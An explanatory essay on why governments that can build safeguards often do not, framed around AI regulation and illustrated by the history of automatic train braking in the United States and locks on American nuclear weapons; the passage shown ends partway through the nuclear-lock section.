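# Political will and technical feasibility in AI regulation: why governments that can build safeguards often do not

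## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

AI regulation is the set of laws, standards and official practices through which governments try to limit the harm that AI can do. Much of the debate concerns safeguards, which are devices, tests, rules or institutions meant to prevent or limit harm. A government might require outside testing of a company's most capable models (independent evaluation), or a technical check that an advanced AI chip is still in the country where its owner may lawfully keep it (location verification). Such proposals are common, but binding requirements are much rarer. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) observes that most existing efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint.

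People who work on AI policy disagree about why governments often do not build safeguards. Many think the tools for overseeing AI largely exist and governments have simply not decided to use them. Others answer that the tools are weaker than their promoters claim, that governments lack the staff to use them, or that declining to act is sometimes right. Another year of engineering research would help little if the main obstacle is political, while a successful campaign for a mandate would produce a law that nobody can obey if the obstacle is technical.

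### The argument in steps

In its simplest form, the argument that politics is the obstacle runs as follows:

1. A safeguard exists, or engineers could soon build it.
2. A government has the authority to require it.
3. The government does not require it.
4. Therefore the obstacle is political.

Ido Sivan-Sevilla, who teaches computer science and public policy, defends a version of this argument for digital technology in general in The Regulatory Review's *Why Is Tech Regulation so Hard?* (2026). He blames misaligned interests, a hostile political and economic environment, and the unequal power and capacity of regulators and companies. He rejects the usual explanation that law can never keep up with technology, known as the "pacing problem".

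The argument is less secure than it looks because its first two premises are ambiguous. A prototype that works in a laboratory may satisfy the first premise for some readers but not others. Technical feasibility is a stricter standard than a working prototype. It requires that people can make the safeguard work reliably enough, at the scale the problem requires, with knowledge they have now or will have soon. In the second premise, "authority" may mean that an agency could act now under an existing statute, or only that a legislature could pass a new one if it had the votes.

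The larger problem is the step to the conclusion that the obstacle is political. A government may have the tool and the legal power but no inspectors, or it may have studied the tool and concluded that it costs more than it saves. Both situations are political in the sense that governments are political bodies, but in that sense the conclusion is true of every case and gives no guidance on what to do. The argument is substantive only if it means that political will is missing and that supplying it would change the outcome.

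### Political will, and the danger of circularity

Linn Hammergren, writing in 1998 about reforms to the rule of law, called political will "the slipperiest concept in the policy lexicon" and complained that people define it only by its absence. *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) gives a short definition: the amount of committed support among decision-makers for a specific remedy to a specific problem. Its longer definition requires four things: a sufficient set of decision-makers, a common understanding of a problem that is formally on the agenda, a commitment to support a remedy, and a shared view of which remedy that is, provided it has some chance of working.

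The number of people whose support is sufficient to make a change depends on the institutions. The American health-care reform of 2009 and 2010 needed a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's approval, but Senate rules also let a minority block a vote unless 60 senators agreed to end debate. The reformers then lost their sixtieth seat in a special election in Massachusetts. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for anyone who can stop a change by refusing to agree to it.

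The fourth part, agreement on a remedy, is easy to overlook. American politicians of both parties largely agreed that Social Security, the public pension system, faced a funding shortfall. Some wanted private accounts, others wanted a mixture of higher taxes and lower benefits, and neither plan attracted enough support. It would be accurate to say that Congress lacked the will to fix pensions, but that would leave out the reason, which was disagreement over how to do it.

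Commitment is the hardest part to observe, because politicians have reasons to feign it. Post and colleagues list indirect signs: whether decision-makers assign analysts and money to the issue, whether they make public statements that would be politically damaging to retract, whether a bill contains penalties, and what their most important constituents want. They also list signs of pretence, including creating a programme without funding it, dismissing an official as a scapegoat, and studying an issue "to death".

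Such signs matter because observers tend to infer political will from the outcome, treating a failure to act as proof that will was lacking and success as proof that it was there. Used this way, "lacked the will" only restates that the government did not act, and no case could count against the argument. Testing the argument requires evidence of will that is independent of the outcome and preferably earlier, such as votes, budgets, staffing and lobbying records. It must also be possible to find will without action, as when a legislature passes and funds a law that its agency then cannot carry out.

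*Understanding Change as Politics not Political Will*, a British government note for development practitioners, quotes Marquette (2020) as saying that "political will" has become "like a resigned shrug to end a difficult conversation". The note recommends looking instead for collective action problems, in which individually sensible choices produce a result that few people want. For example, American politicians recognised that surplus military bases were expensive, but representatives each fought to keep their local base. In the late 1980s Congress set up a commission to list bases for closure, and the president and Congress could accept or reject the list only as a whole. This procedure, along with other factors, made closures possible without requiring representatives to care less about their local bases.

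A test of the argument has to separate political will from state capacity, which Post and colleagues count as part of will. Their reason is a good one, since a politician who votes for a law but denies it funding has not really supported it. But under their definition, every shortage of engineers confirms that the obstacle is political, and no evidence could show that weak agencies are to blame instead. State capacity here means the staff, money, legal powers and skills that a government needs to carry out what it has decided. Deliberate underfunding is still evidence about will, but an agency with a full budget that cannot recruit the specialists it needs has a capacity problem.

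### Binding constraints

A safeguard usually faces several obstacles at once, so even when political will is lacking, something else may be blocking it. Economists face the same problem in explaining slow growth. In the 1990s Brazil and El Salvador carried out impressive reforms and then grew slowly, while the Dominican Republic reformed much less and grew fast for over a decade. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) argues that Brazil and El Salvador had removed many obstacles but perhaps not the binding one, meaning the one that most limited growth.

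Their formal treatment describes an economy with many distortions. Each distortion is a gap, written τ, between what an activity is worth to society (μˢ) and what it is worth to the private people who decide on it (μᵖ). The effect on average welfare, u, of a small change in distortion j is

du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

The first term, λⱼ, is the shadow price of the distortion, or how much welfare would rise if reformers eased it slightly, ignoring any effects on the other distortions. The sum adds up those effects, which can increase, reduce or even reverse the gain. Since reformers can seldom calculate the sum in advance, Hausmann and colleagues advise them to target the distortion with the largest λ. This may not be the largest distortion; for example, a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing does little damage in a country where nobody wants to invest.

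Applied to regulation, a binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would change the outcome even if the other obstacles remained. A resource can be scarce without being the binding constraint. Brazil and El Salvador, for example, both saved little. More saving would plausibly have helped Brazil, where borrowers were desperate for it. In 1998 Brazil's overnight interest rate was above 30 percent after inflation, and its foreign debt had reached 460 percent of exports. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates in a comparison of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks were lending their spare money to firms across the border. More saving there would have lain idle because investors could not find profitable projects.

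Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) later turned this reasoning into four tests. *Constraints Analysis*, a guide from the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American aid agency, states them plainly. Is the price of the missing thing high? Does the outcome change when its supply changes? Do people accept costs or risks to get around the shortage? Do those who need little of it thrive while those who need a lot fail, like camels and hippos in a desert?

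All four have counterparts in regulation. If technology is the constraint, one would expect firms and agencies to pay heavily for better versions of a safeguard, adopt them soon after they appear, improvise substitutes in the meantime, and start with the simplest settings, where a crude device is good enough. If the law is the constraint, a working device is available at a modest price but goes unused, and use jumps when a mandate arrives. It is especially useful to compare two jurisdictions that have access to the same device but different laws.

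An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose a government wants to know where advanced AI chips are. The technology could work on 90 percent of them, the responsible agency has the staff to check 30 percent, and the law reaches 10 percent. If the technology works on every chip the law reaches, and the agency can check them all, the government can locate 10 percent of the chips, the smallest of the three figures.

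| Invented scenario | Technology covers | Agency can check | Law reaches | Chips checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Perfect technology | 100% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Twice the staff | 90% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Wider law | 90% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Wider law and twice the staff | 90% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Neither better technology nor a larger agency changes anything here until the legislature widens the law. Staff then becomes the binding constraint. Something similar happened in the Dominican Republic, where, in Hausmann and colleagues' interpretation, growth itself made weak institutions a more serious constraint until a banking crisis ended the boom in 2002.

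This result assumes that the three groups of chips overlap as much as possible. If they overlapped only by chance, the share of chips checked would be the product of the three figures, 2.7 percent. Perfect technology would then raise it to 3 percent, a small gain for the effort.

The example also holds the law fixed while the technology improves, but in practice the two move together. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) builds a theory of policy choice on the observation that a policy's chance of adoption depends on who gains from it, who loses, and by how much. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a location check costs $200 a chip, and that manufacturers' opposition keeps the law to 10 percent of chips. Engineers then cut the cost to $5, the manufacturers stop fighting, and the legislature extends the law to half of all chips.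 Checks rise from 10 to 30 percent. Strictly, the law was the binding constraint, but engineers loosened it by making the check cheaper. Law can also drive technology, as when a technology-forcing rule requires a result that current products do not yet achieve.

This is the most serious difficulty for anyone who wants to identify a single cause, and *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis 2022) reviews several versions of it raised by critics of growth diagnostics. Aghion and Durlauf object that the method cannot handle cases in which both the supply of something and the demand for it are lacking. Some AI safeguards may be such cases, because no company builds a tool that the law doesn't require, and no legislature requires a tool that hasn't been built. Rodriguez asks why reformers should remove one constraint completely when they could halve two. Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to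 growth*, complains that the method seldom yields priorities in practice, because an analyst can show that almost any problem is a major constraint in some context. MCC usually identifies two or three binding constraints per country. To conclude that politics is the single obstacle to a safeguard, an analyst therefore needs evidence against the other candidates as well as evidence for politics.

### Five explanations for inaction, and a rival

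**Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits.** On this account, governments fail to act because the people who would pay for a safeguard are organised and the people it would protect are not. The theory comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not work for their common interest, even when they all agree on it, unless something compels them or rewards them individually. Everybody receives the benefit whether or not they helped, and one person's help makes no visible difference. Olson's later summary, *collective action* (2008), calculates that a person who acts alone gets a tenth of the resulting benefit in a group of ten, and a millionth in a group of a million. For example, a hypothetical rule might cost five AI developers $20 million each and save ten million people $30 each. The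 public would gain three times what the companies lost, but each company would have good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any citizen would give up an afternoon for $30.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified politics into four types by how widely costs and benefits are spread, as DeLong (1982) summarises in *Models of Regulation*. When both are spread widely, the result is majoritarian politics. When both fall on narrow groups, those groups compete in interest group politics. When a narrow group benefits and the costs are spread widely, the result is client politics. Most proposed AI safeguards appear to belong to the fourth type, which Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, where a narrow group bears the costs and the benefits are spread widely.

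Olson's theory on its own would suggest that such measures hardly ever pass. American environmental law is the obvious counterexample, which Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), attributes to political entrepreneurs. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against consumers, rather than organising consumers themselves. Journalists and rival candidates could use these labels, and environmental groups copied the method with a "Dirty Dozen" list of legislators. Industry sometimes helped too, as when eastern producers of high-sulphur coal joined environmentalists in supporting a requirement for scrubbers on power plants. Melnick judges Olson's model to be more incomplete than wrong. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whom DeLong cites, raised a further objection that bears directly on AI when he asked how Wilson's scheme can apply if nobody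 knows in advance where the costs and benefits will fall.

**Low public attention.** Others put less weight on lobbying and more on how briefly the public stays interested. In a 1955 book that Melnick discusses, Marver Bernstein argued that most regulatory laws come out of brief moments of agitation. Attention then fades, politicians turn to other things, and the new agency, left alone with the industry, gradually gives in to it. On this view, adopting a safeguard depends on a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that changes what is politically possible. If so, governments should act soon after such an event, even though neither the technology nor its cost has changed.

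The **weak state capacity** explanation is that regulators often want to act but cannot. Sivan-Sevilla's article in The Regulatory Review describes agencies that lack the expertise to monitor technology companies, cannot investigate every possible violation, and rely on the companies to do the right thing. On this account, the remedy is more staff and funding, or a stronger enforcer. For example, the European Union gave the European Commission powers to enforce its newer platform laws after national data protection authorities had proved weak. Weak capacity explains poor enforcement better than it explains the absence of a law, because a legislature can pass a law without technical staff. However, legislators may decline to pass a law they know nobody can enforce.

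**Rivalry between states.** A government may want a safeguard but fear that adopting it alone would give a competitor an advantage. Wilkinson and colleagues see the contest between the United States and China this way. Olson's reasoning about group size is less useful here, because he thought a group as small as two dominant parties could strike a bargain. In this explanation the obstacle is mistrust, so verification, or checking whether a party is keeping a rule or agreement, matters a great deal. The explanation is most persuasive for safeguards that would slow a country down, and it does not easily explain why governments fail to adopt inexpensive domestic ones.

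A government may decline to build a safeguard because it has judged that the safeguard is not worth its cost. Those who defend such decisions point to the record of regulation. The law review article *Politics of Unregulation* cites empirical work on many programmes that found large social costs, small public benefits and, often, transfers from the public to a particular group. Officials can also be too cautious. DeLong, drawing on Wilson's book, notes that for an American drug regulator a catastrophe means approving another thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects, rather than the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved. Where this explanation is correct, more political will would make things worse. But lobbyists can also use it as a pretext. One way to tell a real judgement from a pretext is to see whether the opposition weakens when the cost falls or the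 evidence of harm grows.

All five accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the safeguard works. The rival claim is that the technology is not ready. Its proponents say that a device or test that performs well in a demonstration may fail at full scale or against people trying to defeat it, and some add that basic research on how to test AI models is still missing. In that case, a mandate would give false assurance. Even Sivan-Sevilla concedes that regulators struggle to monitor such opaque and complex systems. But part of that opacity comes from a lack of access, which a law can grant. When researchers at New York University wanted to see how Facebook delivers advertisements, for example, the company shut their accounts. The technical part of the problem is the lack of a method for understanding what an inspector finds inside a model, which a law cannot supply.

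### Four questions for each case

The same four questions can separate these explanations, whether the safeguard is a brake on a train or a check on an AI chip.

1. **Did a working safeguard exist?** The answer has to refer to a particular date and scale, since a device may be ready for one railway line or one model of chip years before it is ready for all of them. If the answer is no, the argument fails at its first step.
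2. **What did it cost, compared with what it would save?** An unfavourable ratio supports the people who declined to act. A strongly favourable one makes their judgement harder to defend, and directs attention to who would have had to pay.
3. **Who could block it, and why?** Here the evidence of will that does not depend on the outcome comes in: votes, budgets, lobbying, and the reasons that opponents gave at the time. An agency that could not hire belongs under this question as much as a senator who would not vote.
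4. **What had changed when it was adopted?** This is the growth economists' test of movement. If a disaster came just before adoption and the device was the same as it had been ten years earlier, attention was probably the binding constraint. If the price had just collapsed, engineering deserves some of the credit. Often two things changed within a few months of each other, and the order of events cannot settle which of them mattered. Where a government has still not adopted the safeguard, the question becomes which obstacles have already moved without producing a result.

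## Automatic train braking in the United States, 1969 to 2020

Positive train control (PTC) is a system that stops a train automatically when its driver fails to. American law requires it to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering track where people are working, and trains running through a switch (a movable junction) left in the wrong position. Federal accident investigators first recommended a form of automatic train control in 1970, and the railways finished installing PTC in December 2020. The fifty-year delay was not simply a lack of political will, because for much of that time a calculation supported the regulator's position.

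### How the system works

Most freight railways use a version that finds the train by satellite. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how it operates:

1. Before departure, the railway's central office sends the locomotive's computer a map of the track, the speed limits and the train's movement authority, which is its permission to travel as far as a given point.
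2. During the trip, the computer works out the train's position by GPS. Radio units beside the track report the signals and the position of the switches ahead.
3. From the train's speed and these limits, the computer continuously calculates a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at each point from which the train can still stop in time.
4. If the train gets too close to the curve, the computer warns the driver.
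5. If the driver does not brake soon enough, the system applies the brakes itself.

The curve is the difficult part because trains take so long to stop. If a train travels at speed v, brakes at a constant rate a, and starts braking t seconds after the warning, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

A freight train moving at 60 miles an hour that starts braking after a ten-second delay, then slows by 0.15 metres per second every second, needs about 2.7 kilometres to stop. At 30 miles an hour it needs about 0.7 kilometres, because halving the speed cuts the braking part of the distance to a quarter. These figures are illustrative, and a real system must also allow for the train's weight, the slope of the track and the state of the brakes. It must brake early enough to prevent a crash, but braking too early on every trip slows the whole line.

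### Old devices and a national system

Railways had devices that could stop a train long before anyone proposed PTC. In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the federal railway regulator, ordered 49 railways to install them on about 5,000 miles of track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. By 1947 the devices covered more than 14,100 miles. A typical one applied the brakes if the driver failed to respond to a trackside signal. They were expensive to maintain, and when passenger traffic declined after the Second World War, the commission let railways remove many of them.

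These devices did less than PTC does. In 2013 a Metro-North commuter train in the Bronx ran at 82 miles an hour into a curve with a limit of 30, and four passengers died. The line's automatic train control kept trains apart but did not enforce the speed limit when the track ahead was empty.

Cheap microprocessors and digital radio made something closer to PTC feasible in the 1980s. Burlington Northern ran a system on 250 miles of track in Minnesota from 1987 to 1993. It tested well, but the railway never extended it, because of the cost and, according to GAO, because the technology was immature. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, had modern systems working in Michigan from 2001 and between New Haven and Boston soon afterwards.

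A national system was harder to build because American locomotives often run on other companies' tracks, so each railway's equipment has to communicate with everyone else's, which engineers call interoperability. A joint programme of government and industry tried to design a common standard. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010) reports that the programme's system was not viable as first conceived and that the promised standards were hard to achieve. A crude safeguard existed in 1922, and a few lines had a good one by about 2001, but there was no interoperable system for the whole country when Congress required one in 2008.

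### From Darien to Chatsworth

On 20 August 1969 two Penn Central commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring more than 40. In October 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, to look into whether it could require "a form of automatic train control" wherever a passenger train has to meet another train. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends remedies but cannot order anyone to adopt them.

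People often date the campaign for PTC from this letter. The Railway Age column *PTC’s 50th Anniversary?* objects that the board did not recommend PTC in 1970, and it is right about the wording. The NTSB's own fact sheet, *Implement Positive Train Control in 2015* (2015), more cautiously calls the 1970 proposal "the forerunner to PTC".

In 1971 the NTSB made a much firmer request. It asked for cab signals on all mainline trains and automatic speed control on all passenger trains. Cab signals repeat trackside signals inside the locomotive. The board added that the FRA already had the legal authority to require both, so the agency needed no new statute to act, at least on these simpler devices.

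The NTSB kept asking for automatic braking for decades. In 1975 it blamed another collision partly on the lack of a backup system to control the train. In 1987, after a crash near Boston injured 153 people, it asked the FRA to require automatic train separation, and in 1990 it put this on its first "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements. In February 1996, a collision at Silver Spring, Maryland, killed 11 people. A supplier said at congressional hearings the next month that it could make a system available in 15 months, according to Capital News Service's *Railroads urged to install equipment to prevent collisions* (1996).

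The FRA declined to impose a general mandate. Reports in 1994, 1999 and 2004 all found that the safety benefits were too small to justify the cost. When the board asked again after Silver Spring, the agency replied in 1998 that passenger railways could gain little unless the freight railways sharing their tracks also invested. It also warned that the expense could force cuts in train services and push passengers onto less safe transport. Meanwhile, it spent about $40 million on prototypes, and in 2005 it issued a rule to make voluntary adoption easier.

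By February 2019 the NTSB had investigated 150 accidents since 1969 that it believed PTC would have prevented. A board member told FreightWaves that these accidents had caused 303 deaths and 6,800 injuries. The final count, in NTSB (2021), was 154 accidents, beginning with Darien and ending with Carey, Ohio, in 2019. The totals include accidents from the 1970s, before any railway could have bought such a system, so they overstate the harm an earlier decision could have prevented.

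On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on. People associate the mandate with this accident, which killed 25 people and injured more than 100. Investigators believed that the commuter train's driver had been texting. That section of track had none of the older protective devices either, so safety depended entirely on the driver seeing the signal.

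President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days after the Chatsworth crash. The crash was a focusing event, but it was not the only source of political will, because Congress had started work earlier. In January 2005 a freight train at Graniteville, South Carolina, had run through a wrongly set switch and released chlorine gas, killing nine people and forcing 5,400 from their homes. In October 2007 the House passed a bill to mandate PTC, and the Senate passed an amended version on 1 August 2008, six weeks before Chatsworth. The crash sped up the final negotiations, but it is impossible to know how long they would have taken without it, or whether they would have failed.

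The technology had also advanced. By the time Congress took up the bill, the four largest freight railways had chosen core equipment from the same supplier, Wabtec. But the cost had not fallen to match, and the railways still planned only a very slow rollout.

### Twelve years of installation

Congress set a deadline of 31 December 2015. The mandate covered main lines with regular passenger service, and busy lines that belonged to the largest freight railways and carried gases such as chlorine. Congress listed the accidents that the system had to prevent and left the design to the railways. The rule was partly technology-forcing, since many of the components needed for a national network did not yet exist.

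The railways had to develop more than 20 major components and fit them to about 18,000 locomotives and 38,000 trackside units. By the end of 2012 they had installed about a third of the trackside units and fully equipped less than 1 percent of the locomotives. Of the four largest freight railways, only BNSF expected to meet the deadline, and it had been working on its system since 2003. GAO traced the delays to several causes:

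- **Compatibility.** Software in each railway's central office had to exchange information with other companies' trains, and most freight railways did not expect a final version until 2014. Components that worked in the laboratory sometimes behaved differently on the track.
- **Radio spectrum.** Freight railways had secured most of the frequencies they needed. The Federal Communications Commission told commuter railways to buy theirs from existing licence holders, which was hard in large cities. The commission also asked railways to stop building radio towers that had not gone through environmental review.
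- **Money for commuter lines.** Most commuter railways live on fares and public funds, which the recession had reduced, and PTC competed with overdue repairs. They also had to wait for the freight railways and Amtrak, whose tracks they used and whose systems they were copying.
- **Regulators' staff.** The FRA had ten PTC specialists and one supervisor to review the safety plans of 37 railways. Each plan would run to hundreds of pages, and the agency expected to need six to nine months for each one.

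Bills to postpone the deadline failed in 2012. In May 2015 an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles an hour, more than twice the limit, and eight passengers died. The NTSB concluded that PTC would have prevented the accident. Congress still extended the deadline that October to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had installed their equipment by then. An earlier disaster had helped to bring about the mandate, but after Philadelphia railways still lacked finished software and radio licences. By this stage the main constraint was engineering and capacity, although more firmly committed public money would have helped the commuter lines.

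Lack of effort may still explain some of the delay. BNSF's early start shows that preparation made a difference, and CNN (2019) reported that the industry had repeatedly asked for more time. But GAO, which had no stake in delay, recommended in 2013 that Congress let the FRA grant extensions case by case, because it feared that railways rushing to meet the deadline would install unreliable systems.

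The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020, two days before the last deadline, that positive train control (PTC) was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. The Department of Transportation had contributed about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

### Was refusing a mandate a mistake?

When the FRA wrote the rule that Congress had ordered, it also had to publish an estimate of the rule's costs and benefits over 20 years. The agency discounted future sums, so a dollar counted for less the later it arrived, and valued each life saved at $6 million.

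| FRA estimate, 20 years | 3% discount rate | 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $13.21 billion | $9.55 billion |
| Safety benefit | $674 million | $440 million |
| Cost per dollar of benefit | $19.60 | $21.70 |
| The same, with low cost assumptions | $13.90 | $15.30 |
| The same, with high cost assumptions | $33.50 | $37.00 |

The costs exceed the safety benefits by about 20 to 1, and plausible changes to the inputs do not close that gap. At the 3 percent rate, the benefits would equal the costs only if the FRA valued a life at about $165 million and raised the value of injuries in proportion. The NTSB's casualty figures, which work out to about six deaths and 136 injuries a year, lead to a similar result. At $6 million a life, the deaths come to $36 million a year, against an annual cost of about $880 million. To make up the difference, each injury, many of them minor, would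 have to count for roughly as much as a death.

The most important reply is that the estimate leaves out benefits to the railways' business. PTC could in principle save fuel and keep trains closer to schedule, which might attract freight from the roads and so prevent lorry accidents. The Federal Railroad Administration calculated that, if this happened, total benefits would match costs within 18 years at the lower discount rate and 24 at the higher. It left these gains out of the main estimate because they were so uncertain.

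That caution was reasonable, because the business gains depended on a more ambitious system than the one the railways were installing. To save time, the railways were laying PTC over their existing signals, and GAO found that this kind of system was unlikely to produce business benefits on its own. One railway told GAO that it was already saving 4 to 6 percent of its fuel with other software and might save another 1 or 2 percent with PTC.

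A better objection is that the FRA based its benefits on past accidents, when a chlorine leak like Graniteville's could kill far more people in a city. The agency also did not analyse the uncertainty in its safety benefits. Still, at $6 million a life, PTC would have to prevent more than 2,000 additional deaths in 20 years to close the gap between costs and benefits this way. GAO criticised the estimate for using data about ten years old and considering only one alternative, and was not confident in the exact figures. But it agreed that the costs probably exceeded the benefits.

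Installing PTC cost much more than the FRA expected. The agency had estimated about $4.8 billion, after discounting, for everything except maintenance. Funk (2023), in *Railroad automatic braking system needs improvement to prevent more derailments*, puts the cost of development and installation at roughly $15 billion. Commuter railways alone spent more than $4 billion, according to their trade association, APTA (2021). The system also has gaps. For example, it does not detect where the back of a train is, so it has trouble preventing rear-end collisions.

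The FRA seems more likely to have believed its numbers than to have used them to protect the railways, which would have had to pay. The railways sat on the committee that advised the agency, but the agency was free to reject the committee's advice. It also published the same unfavourable result in 2010, when Congress had made its decision and the finding could no longer block anything. The agency had been willing to regulate in 1998, when it ordered every railway using the New Haven to Boston line to carry Amtrak's new equipment because high-speed trains were about to run there.

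Congress was entitled to value passengers' lives more highly than the FRA's formula did. But the money for PTC could instead have gone to other safety measures. Of 7,695 rail-related deaths in the ten years to February 2016, 95 percent were of people trespassing on the tracks or hit at road crossings, and PTC does not address those deaths. Only 75 were of passengers, and not all of those passengers died in collisions or derailments.

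The refusal to require a national system before 2008 was therefore defensible. It is harder to defend how little the FRA did with older, simpler devices. The NTSB asked for automatic speed control on passenger trains in 1971. In 1983 the FRA reviewed its rules and kept the 1947 threshold, which required protective devices only where trains ran at 80 miles an hour or more. The Congressional Research Service points out that neither Metrolink nor Metro-North had fully installed technology that was already decades old when their accidents happened. The expense of fitting older devices to freight locomotives was reportedly one reason that Chatsworth had none, but railroads could install them without a national standard. After the Bronx derailment the FRA ordered Metro-North to add speed control to its existing signals, and to post a second crew member at certain locations until it had done so.

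## Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States left many of its nuclear weapons without locks long after its laboratories could make them, which suggests that lobbying by companies is not the main reason governments do without safeguards. The railways that would have had to pay for automatic braking sat on the committee that advised their regulator, but no private industry held such a position over these locks, because the government owned both the weapons and the locks. Officials ordered locks for weapons in Europe in 1962, but the country's main land-based missiles probably had no effective lock until 1977, and its submarines had none until the 1990s.

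### How a lock works

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device that keeps anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without a code held by a higher authority. The troops who look after the weapon do not normally know the code, so neither they nor a thief can use it on their own.

The designs of the locks are secret, but the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, infers from public documents that a lock probably interrupts the high-voltage circuit that fires the detonators. A tamper-resistant skin stops people from bypassing the lock to reach the circuit. The first locks were electromechanical switches or plain combination locks. Recent ones take codes of 6 or 12 digits and permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong tries.

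Limiting the number of tries matters as much as lengthening the code. Someone who could try a code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. If a lock had a 12-digit code and allowed only ten tries, the chance of guessing the code would be one in 100 billion.

A weapon fitted with a permissive action link (PAL) does not work without a code, so a PAL can stop a crew that has decided to act without an order. The authorisation codes that the president carries cannot stop such a crew, because they only show that an order is genuine.

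### From a RAND study to Kennedy's order

Fred Iklé worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons. He also wanted more use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing until they detect the conditions of a real attack. He later recalled that a single person with access to a weapon could have set it off (reproduced in Isegoria, *Nuclear Explosion*).

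Congress became concerned about the control of nuclear weapons because of those the United States kept in allied countries, which American law required to remain in American custody. In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, inspected 15 weapon sites in eight countries. Their chairman, Chet Holifield, later told a secret session that they had found "just a token custody", according to the transcript (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands, in case local officers revolted and seized the weapons.

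Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, showed Congress a prototype lock in the spring of 1961. The laboratories worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, so they could develop a lock that the armed services had not requested. The State Department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961) records that the department's lawyers backed an "interlock" that year and criticised a paper on readiness and safety by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Meanwhile, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to allied forces until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. By 1 May 1962 Kennedy had decided to resume sending them, according to *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), which records what officials told the committee's senior members.

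Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes the advice he received from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims for a lock, in order of difficulty:

1. stopping a single deranged person;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements for American control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
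4. making a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not fully protect a weapon that an enemy had seized. That would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tampered with the lock. The Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield missile, had no suitable lock. But for most weapons, a safeguard that met the more modest aims existed by mid-1962.

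The locks were also cheap. The smallest of Wiesner's five options covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft on alert, for about $3 million. Kennedy chose the largest, which covered every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO in Europe, for about $23 million. Wiesner expected the work to take until August 1964. In March 1963 the government gave the programme the highest national priority, according to the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

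The locks cost about $245 million in 2025 dollars. By a rough calculation, even a small reduction in risk would justify that. If an unauthorised explosion killed 100,000 people, and each life were valued at $6 million, as the railway regulator valued it, the loss would be $600 billion. The locks would then be worth their price if they reduced the chance of one such explosion by about 1 in 2,400. No unauthorised nuclear explosion had ever happened, so nobody could estimate that chance from past events in the way the railway regulator did with train crashes. But the armed services' case did not depend on the price.

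### The armed services' objections

Military planners wanted weapons that would always work when the president ordered their use and never work otherwise. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told Holifield's committee in September 1962 that locks could be useful in some places, but that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous". If a lock was badly designed, American troops might be unable to use their weapons after a bomb destroyed the headquarters that held the code.

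This fear of lockout was realistic. Holifield replied that one base had relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. The former missile officer Bruce Blair (2014) describes declassified studies that all concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill or cut off American leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. A lock that depended on a code from Washington would have given the Soviet Union another reason to strike Washington first. The political scientist Vipin Narang argues more generally that a central authority may be unable to send codes at the height of a war.

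The fear of lockout was a technical objection, and it had a partial technical answer. Wiesner reported general agreement that the lock would not make the weapon itself less reliable. The difficulty was delivering the code, and any level of command could hold it. In an emergency, headquarters could release the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then be as ready to use it as before. The choice can be written as a simple inequality. A lock is worth having if

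a × U > b × F

where a is how much it lowers the chance of unauthorised use, U is the harm from such use, b is how much it raises the chance that weapons fail when the president orders their use, and F is the harm from that failure, including weaker deterrence. Moving the code from Washington to a regional headquarters lowers b, but it also lowers a, since more people can now unlock the weapons. If every crew has the code, both fall to about zero and the lock does nothing.

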